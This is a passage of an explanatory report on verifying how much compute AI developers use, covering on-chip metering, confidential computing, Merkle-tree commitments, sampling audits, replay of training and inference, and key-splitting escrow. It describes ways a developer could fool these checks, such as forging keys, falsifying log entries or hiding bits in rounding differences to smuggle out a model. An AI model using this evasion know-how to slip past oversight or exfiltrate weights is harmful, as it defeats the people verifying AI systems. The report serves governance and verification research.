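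Supporters of disclosure argue that the public has a strong interest in this information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California in the xAI case, compares the required summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) accuses large technology companies of acting as gatekeepers to information about how their systems work. xAI answers that only competitors could use the information. Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data, but xAI's argument is stronger for a developer's utilisation rate, because it is much harder to see how a consumer would use that figure.

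The same distinction should apply to compute reports. The public has good reason to know that a developer's model crossed a legal threshold, because it shows which rules the developer has to follow. Once the model is on sale, a regulator could publish that fact with little harm to the developer and still keep the chip counts, dates and utilisation secret.

Redactions are riskier when the company that wants them also decides which ones are justified. A developer has a reason to call an embarrassing finding a trade secret, and readers can't tell whether it has done so. Disclosing that something was redacted helps only a little. A better contract would let the evaluator say whether the missing material affects its conclusions, and would send disputed passages to someone who doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

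## Can the chip report a summary and keep the details to itself?

Secrecy laws and contracts protect a developer's records only after someone else has them. A developer would have less to worry about if its chips counted their own operations and released only a signed total, because a regulator can't leak records it never had. Engineers have worked out in some detail how to do this, but nobody has shown a chip that does it reliably, and the security mode on NVIDIA's current data-centre chips switches off the counters that could supply the total.

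### From a counter to a signed total

In the example run, each of the 50,000 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10^18 an hour. A counter that recorded this hourly would produce 1,440 readings per chip over the 60 days, or 72 million in total. Those readings would show every pause, restart and improvement in the software. The aim is to replace them with the run's total, 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

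The chip has to keep the count in a part of the hardware that the developer can't alter. If the developer's software can write to the counter, the total is no more trustworthy than a figure the developer reports itself. The counter also has to keep its value when the power goes off, or the developer could erase the count by restarting the chip.

At the end of each reporting period, the protected part of the chip adds up its readings and signs the sum with a private key that never leaves the hardware. It needs a reliable clock, because a developer who could change the clock could move some of April's work into May.

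A signature doesn't stop a developer from resending last month's smaller total. As with attestation, the verifier can prevent that by sending a fresh random number, or nonce, for the chip to sign with each report. Numbering the reports with a monotonic counter, which can only go up, lets the verifier see when one is missing.

Someone still has to combine 50,000 signed totals. If they all go to the regulator, it learns how many chips the developer has and, from the dates, how well the developer uses them. One protected processor could instead check the signatures, add up the totals and sign only the sum, or the developer could prove the sum with a zero-knowledge proof. Either way, the regulator needs a list of the chips that should have reported.

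Finally, the chips erase the hourly readings. This protects the developer from anyone who breaks into the data centre later, but it also makes a suspicious total impossible to investigate. A chip that was broken for a week and a chip that somebody tampered with could report the same low figure. A cautious regulator might prefer the developer to keep the readings under seal.

### The flexible guarantee design

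Petrie and Aarne (2025) give the fullest design, called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG), in *Part II* of a three-part report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. FlexHEG's main component is a guarantee processor, a small chip that monitors an AI chip, checks its work against an agreed rule and signs a certificate if the work complies. Because the guarantee processor is small and simple, its makers could publish its whole design without exposing the AI chip's trade secrets.

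A secure enclosure surrounds both chips to stop anyone with physical access from feeding the guarantee processor false readings or extracting its key. If inspectors only want to verify past use, the enclosure has to show signs of tampering. If the developer is making promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want a break-in to destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. The enclosure is difficult to build, partly because it has to keep tools out while letting out the heat from an AI chip, which can reach 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne think government attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say at what cost per chip.

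The guarantee processor also needs trustworthy readings. One option is to put a component called an interlock on the only route by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The interlock can inspect everything that passes and encrypt what leaves, so only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. They suggest building the interlock into a replacement network card, which another company could make without redesigning the AI chip.

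Some rules depend on what the operations were for. For these, the developer would declare a compute graph, a list of every operation in the workload with its inputs and outputs. An entry might record that chip 7 multiplied two blocks of numbers and sent the result to chip 8. The guarantee processor would check a random sample of the entries by recomputing them. A developer can declare the whole graph in advance only if the steps are the same whatever the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determines which parameters each token uses, so the developer would have to declare operations as they happen.

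A compute graph contains much of what a developer wants to hide, including the model's architecture, so it would have to stay inside the protected hardware. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that the graph would grow by 10 KB per second for each chip, which for the example run comes to 0.5 GB per second and about 2.6 million GB over the 60 days. At that size, the guarantee processors would have to divide up the checking and condense the graph as they went along.

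### Counting across many chips

A compute total is one of the few summaries that the hardware can produce without storing the graph. Adding up the operations that all the chips performed in a month is simple, because each operation runs on only one chip. Working out how much compute went into a particular model is harder, because the chips constantly exchange partial results.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The true total is 3,000. Their solution is to keep a separate entry for every chip:

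1. The operator switches each chip off and on again, which clears any earlier work from its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session number for the chip and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists each contributing chip and that chip's count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own log. For chips already on the list, it keeps the higher count.

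In the example, the returned message lists 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. The first chip already has its own 2,000, so it adds only the 1,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for 50,000 chips would be about 1.5 MB, which is small compared with the data the chips normally exchange.

Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. The example run stops twice because of chip faults and restarts from a checkpoint. If the checkpoint were loaded as an ordinary file, the count would restart from zero, and the finished model would seem to have used only the last 18 days of compute, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The checkpoint therefore needs a signed certificate containing the log, so that the next session can add to that log.

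Petrie and Aarne suggest that when data has no certificate, an auditor could vouch for its origin, or the developer could have to wait before using it. If the hardware halts at 10^26 FLOP and the wait is three months, a developer trying to reach 10^27 FLOP by repeatedly restarting from its own checkpoints would need at least 30 months.

The log reveals more than the total because it lists every chip and its count. A developer would want to keep the log for combining checkpoints and give the regulator only the sum, or a certificate that the sum is below the threshold. The method may also miss work that a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic training data. This omission matters little for a threshold on a single model, but it could lead to an underestimate of a firm's total.

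The weakest part of the scheme is the count on each chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can obtain. They suggest reading the AI chip's performance counters, examining the code sent to it, or estimating from its power use. Counters and code are reliable only if the AI chip is, and the interlock's main attraction was that it avoided that assumption. A power estimate would be harder to fake but probably too rough to detect a run only 4% over the threshold.

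### What NVIDIA's chips can do now

The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, according to Ansari. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists the readings available to customers, including memory bandwidth and the activity of the circuits that do arithmetic at different precisions. The counters exist to help engineers speed up their programs. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but also the most vulnerable to cheating, because they are accessible through firmware and were not designed to resist tampering.

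The chips also have the keys needed to sign a total. NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A customer can use the certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate. But the chip's attestation covers its firmware, driver and settings, not how much work it has done.

Attestation is part of what NVIDIA calls confidential computing, which extends a TEE on a server's main processor to include the GPU. Confidential computing is meant mainly for customers who rent machines and don't want the cloud provider to see their data. The hardware encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU and prevents the machine's operator from reading the GPU's memory.

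In confidential computing mode, the performance counters are off because somebody could use them to infer what the chip is doing, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). According to ACM Queue, the hardware keeps them off, so a customer can't turn them back on in software. NVIDIA provides a debugging mode in which the counters work, but it describes that mode's security protections as disabled. A GPU in debugging mode also fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes for the H100.

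A developer using these chips therefore has to choose between hiding a workload and letting the hardware meter it. This looks like a product decision NVIDIA could change. Frequent readings can expose a model's design, as Chaudhuri and colleagues showed with power and temperature, but a monthly total reveals far less. NVIDIA could block all ordinary software from reading the counters and have protected firmware release one signed total a month, though its documentation describes no such feature.

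Until then, approved training software could count its own operations inside the TEE and include the result in a signed report, but the report would cover only that program's work. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the operator could start a second protected environment with no monitoring. NVIDIA's system assigns each GPU to one environment at a time, so the second would need other GPUs or would have to wait until the first released its GPUs. The first program's count would miss the second environment's work in either case. The operator can also switch confidential computing off altogether. Only a counter built into the chip that keeps running in all these cases would catch the extra work.

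Each confidential computing environment also protects only a few chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe environments with up to eight GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, although Ansari later wrote, in April 2026, that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs. The example run would need 6,250 eight-GPU environments, all exchanging data. The usual method for moving data directly between GPUs in different machines does not work in confidential computing mode (NVIDIA, 2025).

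The alternative is to send the data through each server's main processor. When NVIDIA introduced the feature on the H100, it measured the encrypted link to that processor at about 4 GB per second, while each chip in the example run exchanges 21 GB per second over the network. Newer chips can encrypt the link in hardware, which is faster. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown on its Blackwell Ultra chips, but it tested running a finished model, not training one.

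### How far away is a built-in meter?

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by readiness. Cloud billing records are deployable today. Ansari classes on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and counts it among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need most. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power, which is only one part of the design.

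Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun when the taxonomy came out, that would have happened in late 2031 at the earliest and possibly not until 2034. Petrie and Aarne similarly expect AI chips with built-in flexHEG parts to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace those without. They want the system in place by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies are planning, which is why they are interested in replacing network cards.

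Another design in the taxonomy spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip. Each block holds an allowance of compute that runs down with use. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops part of the chip unless a regulator renews the allowance. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure would protect them all.

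Ansari recommends adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are cooperative, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The two settings need different hardware mainly because they differ in who makes the chip and who controls its keys.

### Whose key signs the total?

Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's private key, or can certify new keys as genuine, could sign any report without having the chip. If someone at the manufacturer certified a false key, the example developer could report a forged total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP without tampering with its counters. Inspectors could then examine all 50,000 chips and find nothing wrong.

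A domestic regulator can probably accept that risk. If an American agency is checking an American developer, the chip manufacturer has little to gain from helping one customer hide a few per cent of its compute, and it could lose the trust of every customer that relies on its keys. The agency could question the manufacturer's staff or seek its records through the courts. Petrie and Aarne think that software backed by TEEs may be secure enough for domestic rules, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the TEEs. The case for accepting the risk is weaker if the manufacturer owns a stake in the developer.

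A rival state has no such hold over the manufacturer. If China were checking an American data centre, it would have to consider that the American government could order or persuade the manufacturer to secretly certify a false key. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

The prover has reasons for distrust too. A Chinese developer might suspect that an American guarantee processor sends more than the total back to the US, or contains a hidden way to shut down the developer's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the flexHEG report, recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

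A government is also a much stronger attacker than a company. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's confidential computing is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a state that controls the building has plenty of time to attempt them. Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs through physical access, side channels and software flaws, although manufacturers have patched many of the weaknesses.

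Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem with TEEs is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. An auditor can rebuild a program from its published source code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. Nobody can do the same for a chip, because its design, supply chain and manufacture are largely hidden. If an auditor inspects the factory, everyone else still has to trust the auditor. Gloria Z is still fairly optimistic, because companies that sell private AI services also want hardware they can verify, and some commercial products already include security chips with open designs.

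Publishing the design doesn't show who put the key in the chip. One answer is a physically unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so the manufacturer never has to supply one. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that every country monitoring the factory publish its own list of the chips' public keys. A forged key would stand out because the other countries' lists wouldn't include it.

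Aarne and Petrie would go further for rival states and have them design the enclosure together, justifying each choice to one another, because hidden weaknesses are harder to find in physical defences than in code or chip logic. If two blocs couldn't work that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

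They also want an international body to test a random one in 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker added 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. To bring the example run's total below 10^26 FLOP, about 1,800 of its chips would have to report nothing, and the sample would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of those. Sampling protects much less against model theft, because one compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

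All these remedies require rival governments to cooperate closely on hardware and to let each other's inspectors into chip factories. Governments that refuse could use designs that need no mutually trusted chip. For example, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that gives the verifier only hashes of a data centre's traffic.

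## How can a log be sealed now and checked later?

A developer can commit to its log without showing it to anyone by sending a verifier one short string for each period. The verifier then chooses a few entries for the developer to reveal. Because the verifier chooses only after receiving the string, the developer can't tell in advance which entries have to be right. This arrangement, called commit-then-challenge, keeps the log in the developer's building.

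### From a full log to one short string

The developer in the running example could seal its 72 million hourly chip readings as follows:

1. It records each reading with the chip's number and the hour.
2. It adds a fresh random salt to each reading and hashes the two together.
3. It arranges the hour's 50,000 hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, then pairs and hashes the results until only one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
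4. It sends the root to the verifier at the end of the hour.
5. It keeps the readings and the salts.
6. Months later, the verifier picks some entries at random.
7. The developer hands over those readings, their salts and the few hashes that connect each one to its root.

Suppose a tree has eight entries and the verifier asks for the third. The developer reveals entry 3 and its salt, along with the hashes for entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The verifier hashes entry 3 with its salt, then combines the result with each of the other three hashes in turn. If the final result matches the root, entry 3 was in the log when the developer sent the root.

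Doubling the log adds only one hash to this procedure. A log of 2^30 entries, or about a billion, could hold a reading from each of the 50,000 chips about every four minutes. For a log that size, the developer reveals 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is less than a kilobyte. Sending the verifier the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 GB.

The developer has to send the roots at fixed times because it can change any entry until it sends the root covering that entry. With one root for the whole run, it would have two months to edit the log. Hourly roots reduce that to an hour, and the verifier would notice if one were missing.

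The number of hashes in an opening roughly reveals the chip count. An opening that takes 16 hashes, for example, means the tree has between 32,769 and 65,536 entries. A developer could hide the chip count by filling the tree with blank entries, each with its own salt.

### Why every entry needs its own salt

Without a salt, a single utilisation reading is even easier to guess than a chip count. If the developer records it to the nearest 0.1%, it has only 1,001 possible values. The verifier already knows the chip numbers and the hours, so a laptop could work out the whole log almost at once.

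The proof for an entry includes the hash of its neighbour, so in the eight-entry tree a verifier checking entry 3 also receives the hash of entry 4. Without a salt, the verifier could hash each of the 1,001 possible values until one matched, and so learn entry 4 too. Each entry needs its own salt, because the developer would reveal a shared salt with the first entry it opened. At 32 bytes each, the salts for all 72 million readings take up only about 2.3 GB.

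### Fingerprints of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early design for AI chips, in which a chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and save a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write. If the moments were predictable, a developer could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. At Shavit's suggested rate of one copy per chip every ten days on average, the example run would leave about 300,000 hashes.

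The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the training data in order, the settings and the regular checkpoints, but would give the verifier only hashes of it. When inspectors read a hash from a chip, the developer would have to provide the matching weights and show that the training recorded in the transcript produces them.

Inspectors would need to visit only a sample of the chips. For a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation. But the calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, so it wouldn't apply to the example run, which is 4% over.

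A developer might fake the transcript. For example, it could claim that the weights an inspector found were the random starting values and that no training had happened yet. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explores ways to detect fake transcripts without repeating the whole training run. A government that repeated every run would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

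One of their tests relies on a model doing unusually well on text it has just trained on. The verifier takes a few examples from the data the developer says it used between two checkpoints, and compares the two checkpoints' performance on them. If performance improves no more than it does on text the model never saw, the developer probably didn't use that data. The researchers saw the effect in GPT-2 and in models of up to a billion parameters. They also had the developer fix its random seed and data order, so that it couldn't easily construct a second training history leading to the same weights.

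These checks use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, though the verifier sometimes also has to retrain a few segments. They will probably miss a change to a handful of examples, and Choi and colleagues don't claim the checks are provably secure. They also assume that the verifier can see the data and the weights, and leave confidentiality to later work.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* uses a Merkle tree for a different purpose, to find the step where two training runs diverge. An auditor retrains the model, and both sides store their weights in a tree. If the roots differ, they compare the two halves, then the halves of the half that differs, until they reach the disputed step. With a 5-second step, the example run has about a million steps, so 20 comparisons would be enough. The search takes very little work, but the auditor has to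 do a second training run first.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Shavit's design depends on the chip's firmware, which a rival state has little reason to trust. Cankaya and colleagues would instead place network taps on the data centre's outside cables to copy passing traffic and hash its packets in groups. The developer would store the traffic and produce the matching part when challenged.

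The designers have to decide how much traffic goes into each hash. With one hash per packet, the verifier can challenge a tiny piece of work but must store a huge number of hashes. With one hash per month, it stores almost nothing but must recompute a month of work to check the hash.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed in the most wasteful case, where 100,000 chips serve customers and send each token in its own packet. The hashes would take up 200 petabytes (200 million GB) a year, and the developer's copy of the traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient packaging would reduce the data by several orders of magnitude.

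A packet with one token is also easy to guess, since a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an attacker with a single Bitcoin-mining chip could recover any meaningful sequence shorter than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing about 100 packets at a time. A salt added by the tap would protect the developer less, because the verifier supplies the hashing hardware and might know the salt.

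Cankaya's draft for rival states uses the same taps as part of a larger system. The tap doesn't interpret the traffic, so a hash might cover half of one customer's answer and the beginning of another's. The developer therefore writes a manifest listing which hashes correspond to which requests or files. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a false label would show up when somebody opened the traffic. The tap also doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

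The draft separates collecting evidence from judging it. A verifier could recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool tests that nobody had written yet. This is an advantage over a classifier that has to decide immediately. But unless the developer can reproduce customers' prompts and answers exactly, they must be kept for as long as the agreement lasts, and a thief would value them far more than a list of chip-hours.

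Nobody has built and tested the complete tap, although engineers already use its main components in financial and military networks. Taps at the boundary also don't capture activity that stays inside the data centre, so finding unrecorded work requires other evidence.

### How many entries the verifier has to open

Suppose a fraction p of the entries is false and the verifier opens n of them at random. Each opening misses the false entries with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one is:

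detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Checking 300 entries gives about a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% of the entries are false. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The table gives the exact minimum number of checks for a 95% chance.

| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much bigger than the sample. Checking 3,000 of the example run's 72 million readings would expose only 0.004% of them.

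The developer would need to hide about 3.6% of its compute to bring the example run below 10^26 FLOP. If it recorded zero for 3.6% of the readings, 83 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one zero. If it instead lowered every reading by 3.6%, every entry would be false, but the verifier would notice only if it could measure each chip's work to within less than 3.6%.

Checking a sample also works poorly when a violation affects very few entries. If one reading among 72 million were false, 3,000 checks would miss it more than 99.99% of the time. Missing it is harmless if the entry is one chip's reading for one hour, but not if it is the only record of a forbidden model leaving the facility.

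Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the exact chance of finding a problem in a short log, where each check noticeably reduces the number of entries left. With 200 entries and ten checks, that chance is 5% if one entry is false, 22.8% if five are, and 40.9% if ten are.

They also tried choosing which entries to check by focusing on training steps where the model's errors or weights changed unusually. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the 15% of steps that looked most suspicious included 9 of 15 steps in which the researchers had secretly changed the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the weights), but only 1 of 15 steps in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. The researchers used their knowledge of where the violations were to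 decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor couldn't do. A developer that knew the method could also smooth out its records to hide unusual changes.

### Who picks the entries, and when?

The formula assumes that the developer commits to the log before the verifier randomly picks which entries to check. If the developer knew the picks before committing, it could correct just those entries.

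A developer could also cheat by preparing several versions of the log and submitting one that would pass. This is possible if the random choice of entries depends on a public number that the developer can see before deciding which root to submit. With 1% false entries and 300 checks, each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the developer would need about 20 attempts on average. To prevent this, the design by Xia and colleagues has the auditor acknowledge the root first. It then selects the entries by combining the sealed log with the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Their working prototype used locally generated random numbers instead of the beacon.

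Two rival states could generate the number together. Cankaya and colleagues describe a method for doing this in another part of their device. Each side commits to a random value, both reveal their values, and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result after seeing the other's value.

Random selection also protects the developer from a verifier that would choose the most revealing entries, but it doesn't hide averages. If a verifier reads 300 random utilisation figures that typically vary by 10 percentage points, their average will usually be within about one point of the true average, which developers want to keep private. This is a strong reason to examine opened entries in a place that releases only a verdict.

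### Running the computation again

An opened entry shows what the developer wrote. To check whether it is right, the verifier can repeat the recorded computation and compare the results. This is difficult because the same computation can give slightly different results when repeated on AI chips, even if the developer recorded it honestly.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles at once. The same prompt can therefore produce different digits at busy and quiet times.

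A verifier could accept small differences, but a cheat could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with a strict statistical check, about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. Across 200,000 busy chips, that would be enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days.

Cankaya (2026) tested whether the differences are random in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. He ran trained language models with standard, unmodified software on rented NVIDIA chips, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs of the same batches gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format and way of splitting the model across chips stayed the same. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also gave identical results. For shorter texts, changing the number of other requests in the batch usually changed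 the output, but changing the contents of those requests never did.

The only truly random differences came from some models stored in compressed integer formats. Their software let parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finished.

To repeat a computation exactly, the verifier therefore needs five pieces of information:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
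- how the developer divided the model among its chips
- the versions of the software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the batch size adds one whole number per step to the log. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list that includes the order of requests, the contents of the cache and the state of the random-number generator. It warns that a replay can still fail even if all of these are recorded.

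The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round their results. In the most complicated part of a model with four billion parameters, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. If 0.1% of records were false, checking 3,200 text sequences a day would catch this with 96% probability. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the paper estimates that these checks would take the raw computing power of about three server processors. Imitating the rounding would raise that at least tenfold, to about 30 or more.

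Software that gives the same answer at every batch size would remove batch size from the list, but sources disagree about how much it reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version for language models cut throughput by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%, while Cankaya puts the loss at about 20% for the original work and notes that DeepSeek claims a negligible loss for its own. The software would also remove useful evidence, because when batch size affects the result, a developer that secretly processes extra requests alongside the declared ones leaves a trace in the output.

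### Replaying a training run

Cankaya's tests cover only finished models. Training adds steps in which many chips combine their results, and some standard software combines them in an unpredictable order. Deterministic versions exist, but they can be slower.

Xia and colleagues tested replay on training, for cases where a client pays another company to fine-tune a model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted three violations. One was a false figure for how much the weights had changed at step 35. The auditor's program drew ten random steps and accepted the first seven. It then rejected step 35, where the log gave a change of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The program stopped there, so it never reached step 51, where the researchers had planted a skipped update. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for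 the training.

In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. The auditor used the same type of chip and software as the trainer. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1% to the time per step. Forcing the chips to compute repeatably added much more time, and the whole system slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13–50%, depending on text length. That slowdown would stretch the example's 60 days to between 68 and 90.

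Replaying the example run would also take a lot of computation, because the verifier has to start from a checkpoint and the log records one about every three hours, or every 2,160 steps. To check a random step, the verifier would repeat an average of an hour and a half of work on a cluster like the original. Doing that separately for 300 steps would take almost 19 days. Saving a 12 TB checkpoint every five steps, as in the test, would shorten the replays but produce about 2.5 million TB of data.

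Challenging whole segments between checkpoints would take less compute. The run has 480 segments, and if a tenth of them were false, replaying 28 would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. That would still occupy 50,000 chips for three and a half days, or about 6% of the original compute. The tests from Choi and colleagues need less compute and look more practical for a first pass, with replay for the segments that look wrong.

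A replay also needs the model, software and data that the hashes were meant to keep secret. In the fine-tuning tests, the auditor saw all three. That is acceptable when the auditor is the client who supplied the data, but a developer would not give them to a regulator's contractor, let alone a rival state.

### When the results don't match

A sealed log can be false from the start. If the developer records a small permitted job, replaying it will confirm the recorded result, but not that the chips spent the whole month on that job. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a successful audit doesn't show how much compute the provider used.

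An honest log can also fail the check. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Basaran, 2026) points out that chips can produce wrong results without reporting an error. Someone may also have recorded the wrong software version. Suppose one honest entry in 10,000 fails for reasons like these. With 3,000 checks, an honest developer would have about a 26% chance of at least one mismatch, and so of being falsely suspected.

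If a verifier allows a few mismatches, someone could cheat within that allowance. Looking at the pattern of mismatches might work better. Mismatches that all come from one chip suggest a fault, while mismatches across thousands of chips on the same night are harder to explain that way. To find the pattern, the verifier has to open more entries, so the developer loses more privacy.

Cankaya's draft distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the cause could be a false record or a technical problem, so the two sides have to investigate. Each side also runs the check on its own computers. If their verdicts disagree, no result leaves the building and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

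Even that last rule leaks a little, because a verifier's computer could be rigged to give a wrong answer that signals one bit about the secret data it had seen. The draft therefore calls for an agreed limit on such faults, but it doesn't settle what an investigation should involve. Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse if every bug counts as a violation, but the checks will deter nobody if the developer can blame any mismatch on a bug. The draft invites readers to propose a procedure that would satisfy both sides, and suggests drawing on lessons from verifying agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

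## Who could hold the raw logs in escrow, and when would they be released?

A sealed log stays in the developer's building, so the developer can still delete it, refuse to open it, or go bankrupt and leave nobody who can find it. Escrow guards against this by placing a copy with a third party, which releases it only under conditions all parties agreed to in advance. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for putting AI workload logs in escrow. The closest proposal would have cloud providers keep the records, and the other precedents are analogies from arms control, financial markets and encryption policy.

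Some designs don't need a third party to hold the logs. In the working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which relies on the network taps and hashes described earlier, the developer keeps the data and fails the check if it doesn't produce the data. The draft assumes that a cheater must stay hidden and will give up once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

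Escrow is useful when somebody needs the contents of the logs, for example to find out after an accident which jobs were running and on which chips. With an escrowed copy, METR and Redwood Research would not have had to depend on OpenAI for transcripts when they investigated the hacking of Hugging Face. Escrow adds little if the verifier only wants to know whether the developer is honest.

### Three ways to deposit a log

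In the simplest arrangement, the third party can read the log it holds. It can answer a narrow question, such as whether any job in March used more than 40,000 chips, without passing the log to anyone. But the developer has to trust it completely, because one dishonest employee or break-in would expose the whole log. The training-data tests from Choi and colleagues assume a trusted reader of this kind.

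Alternatively, the developer could encrypt the log, deposit the encrypted copy and keep the key. A hacker who broke into the holder's computers, or a government that seized them, would get nothing useful. But the developer can refuse to hand over the key or claim to have lost it. The deposit then protects only against deletion of the log, and the verifier is hardly better off than if it had only a hash of the log.

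The third arrangement splits the key among several holders, so that no single holder can open the log or block its release. If opening it takes any three of five holders, the log stays sealed even if two are hacked or bribed, and it can still be opened if two disappear. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three were compromised would be about 0.1%.

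That figure depends mostly on the assumption that the holders are independent, but three holders in the same country could all receive the same court order at the same time.

### How to split a key

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. It uses the fact that three points are enough to fix a curve of the form s + ax + bx², while two points are not. Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and calculates 42 + 5x + 3x² for each holder:

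| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

The developer then destroys the two random numbers. If holders 1, 3 and 5 want to open the log, they know that

s + a + b = 50
s + 3a + 9b = 84
s + 5a + 25b = 142

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2a + 8b = 34, and subtracting the second from the third gives 2a + 16b = 58. So b is 3, a is 5, and the key s is 42. Any other three holders would get the same answer.

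Holders 1 and 2 can't find the key on their own, but with ordinary whole numbers they would learn that it is even, because their two equations reduce to s = 36 + 2b. Real systems prevent this by dividing every result by a large prime number and keeping only the remainder, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. They also use keys of about 77 digits, which nobody can guess.

Only the key needs to be split among the holders, who could all store the same encrypted log. In the example run, the log of 72 million hourly readings and their salts would fit on a memory stick. Escrow would be much less practical for the complete traffic that network taps copy.

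Three holders acting together could still open the log in secret. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes transparent decryption, in which each holder checks for proof that a request meets agreed transparency conditions before using its share. Every proper opening therefore leaves evidence that the developer could inspect. This works as long as at least three of the five holders follow the rule, because the other two can't open the log by themselves.

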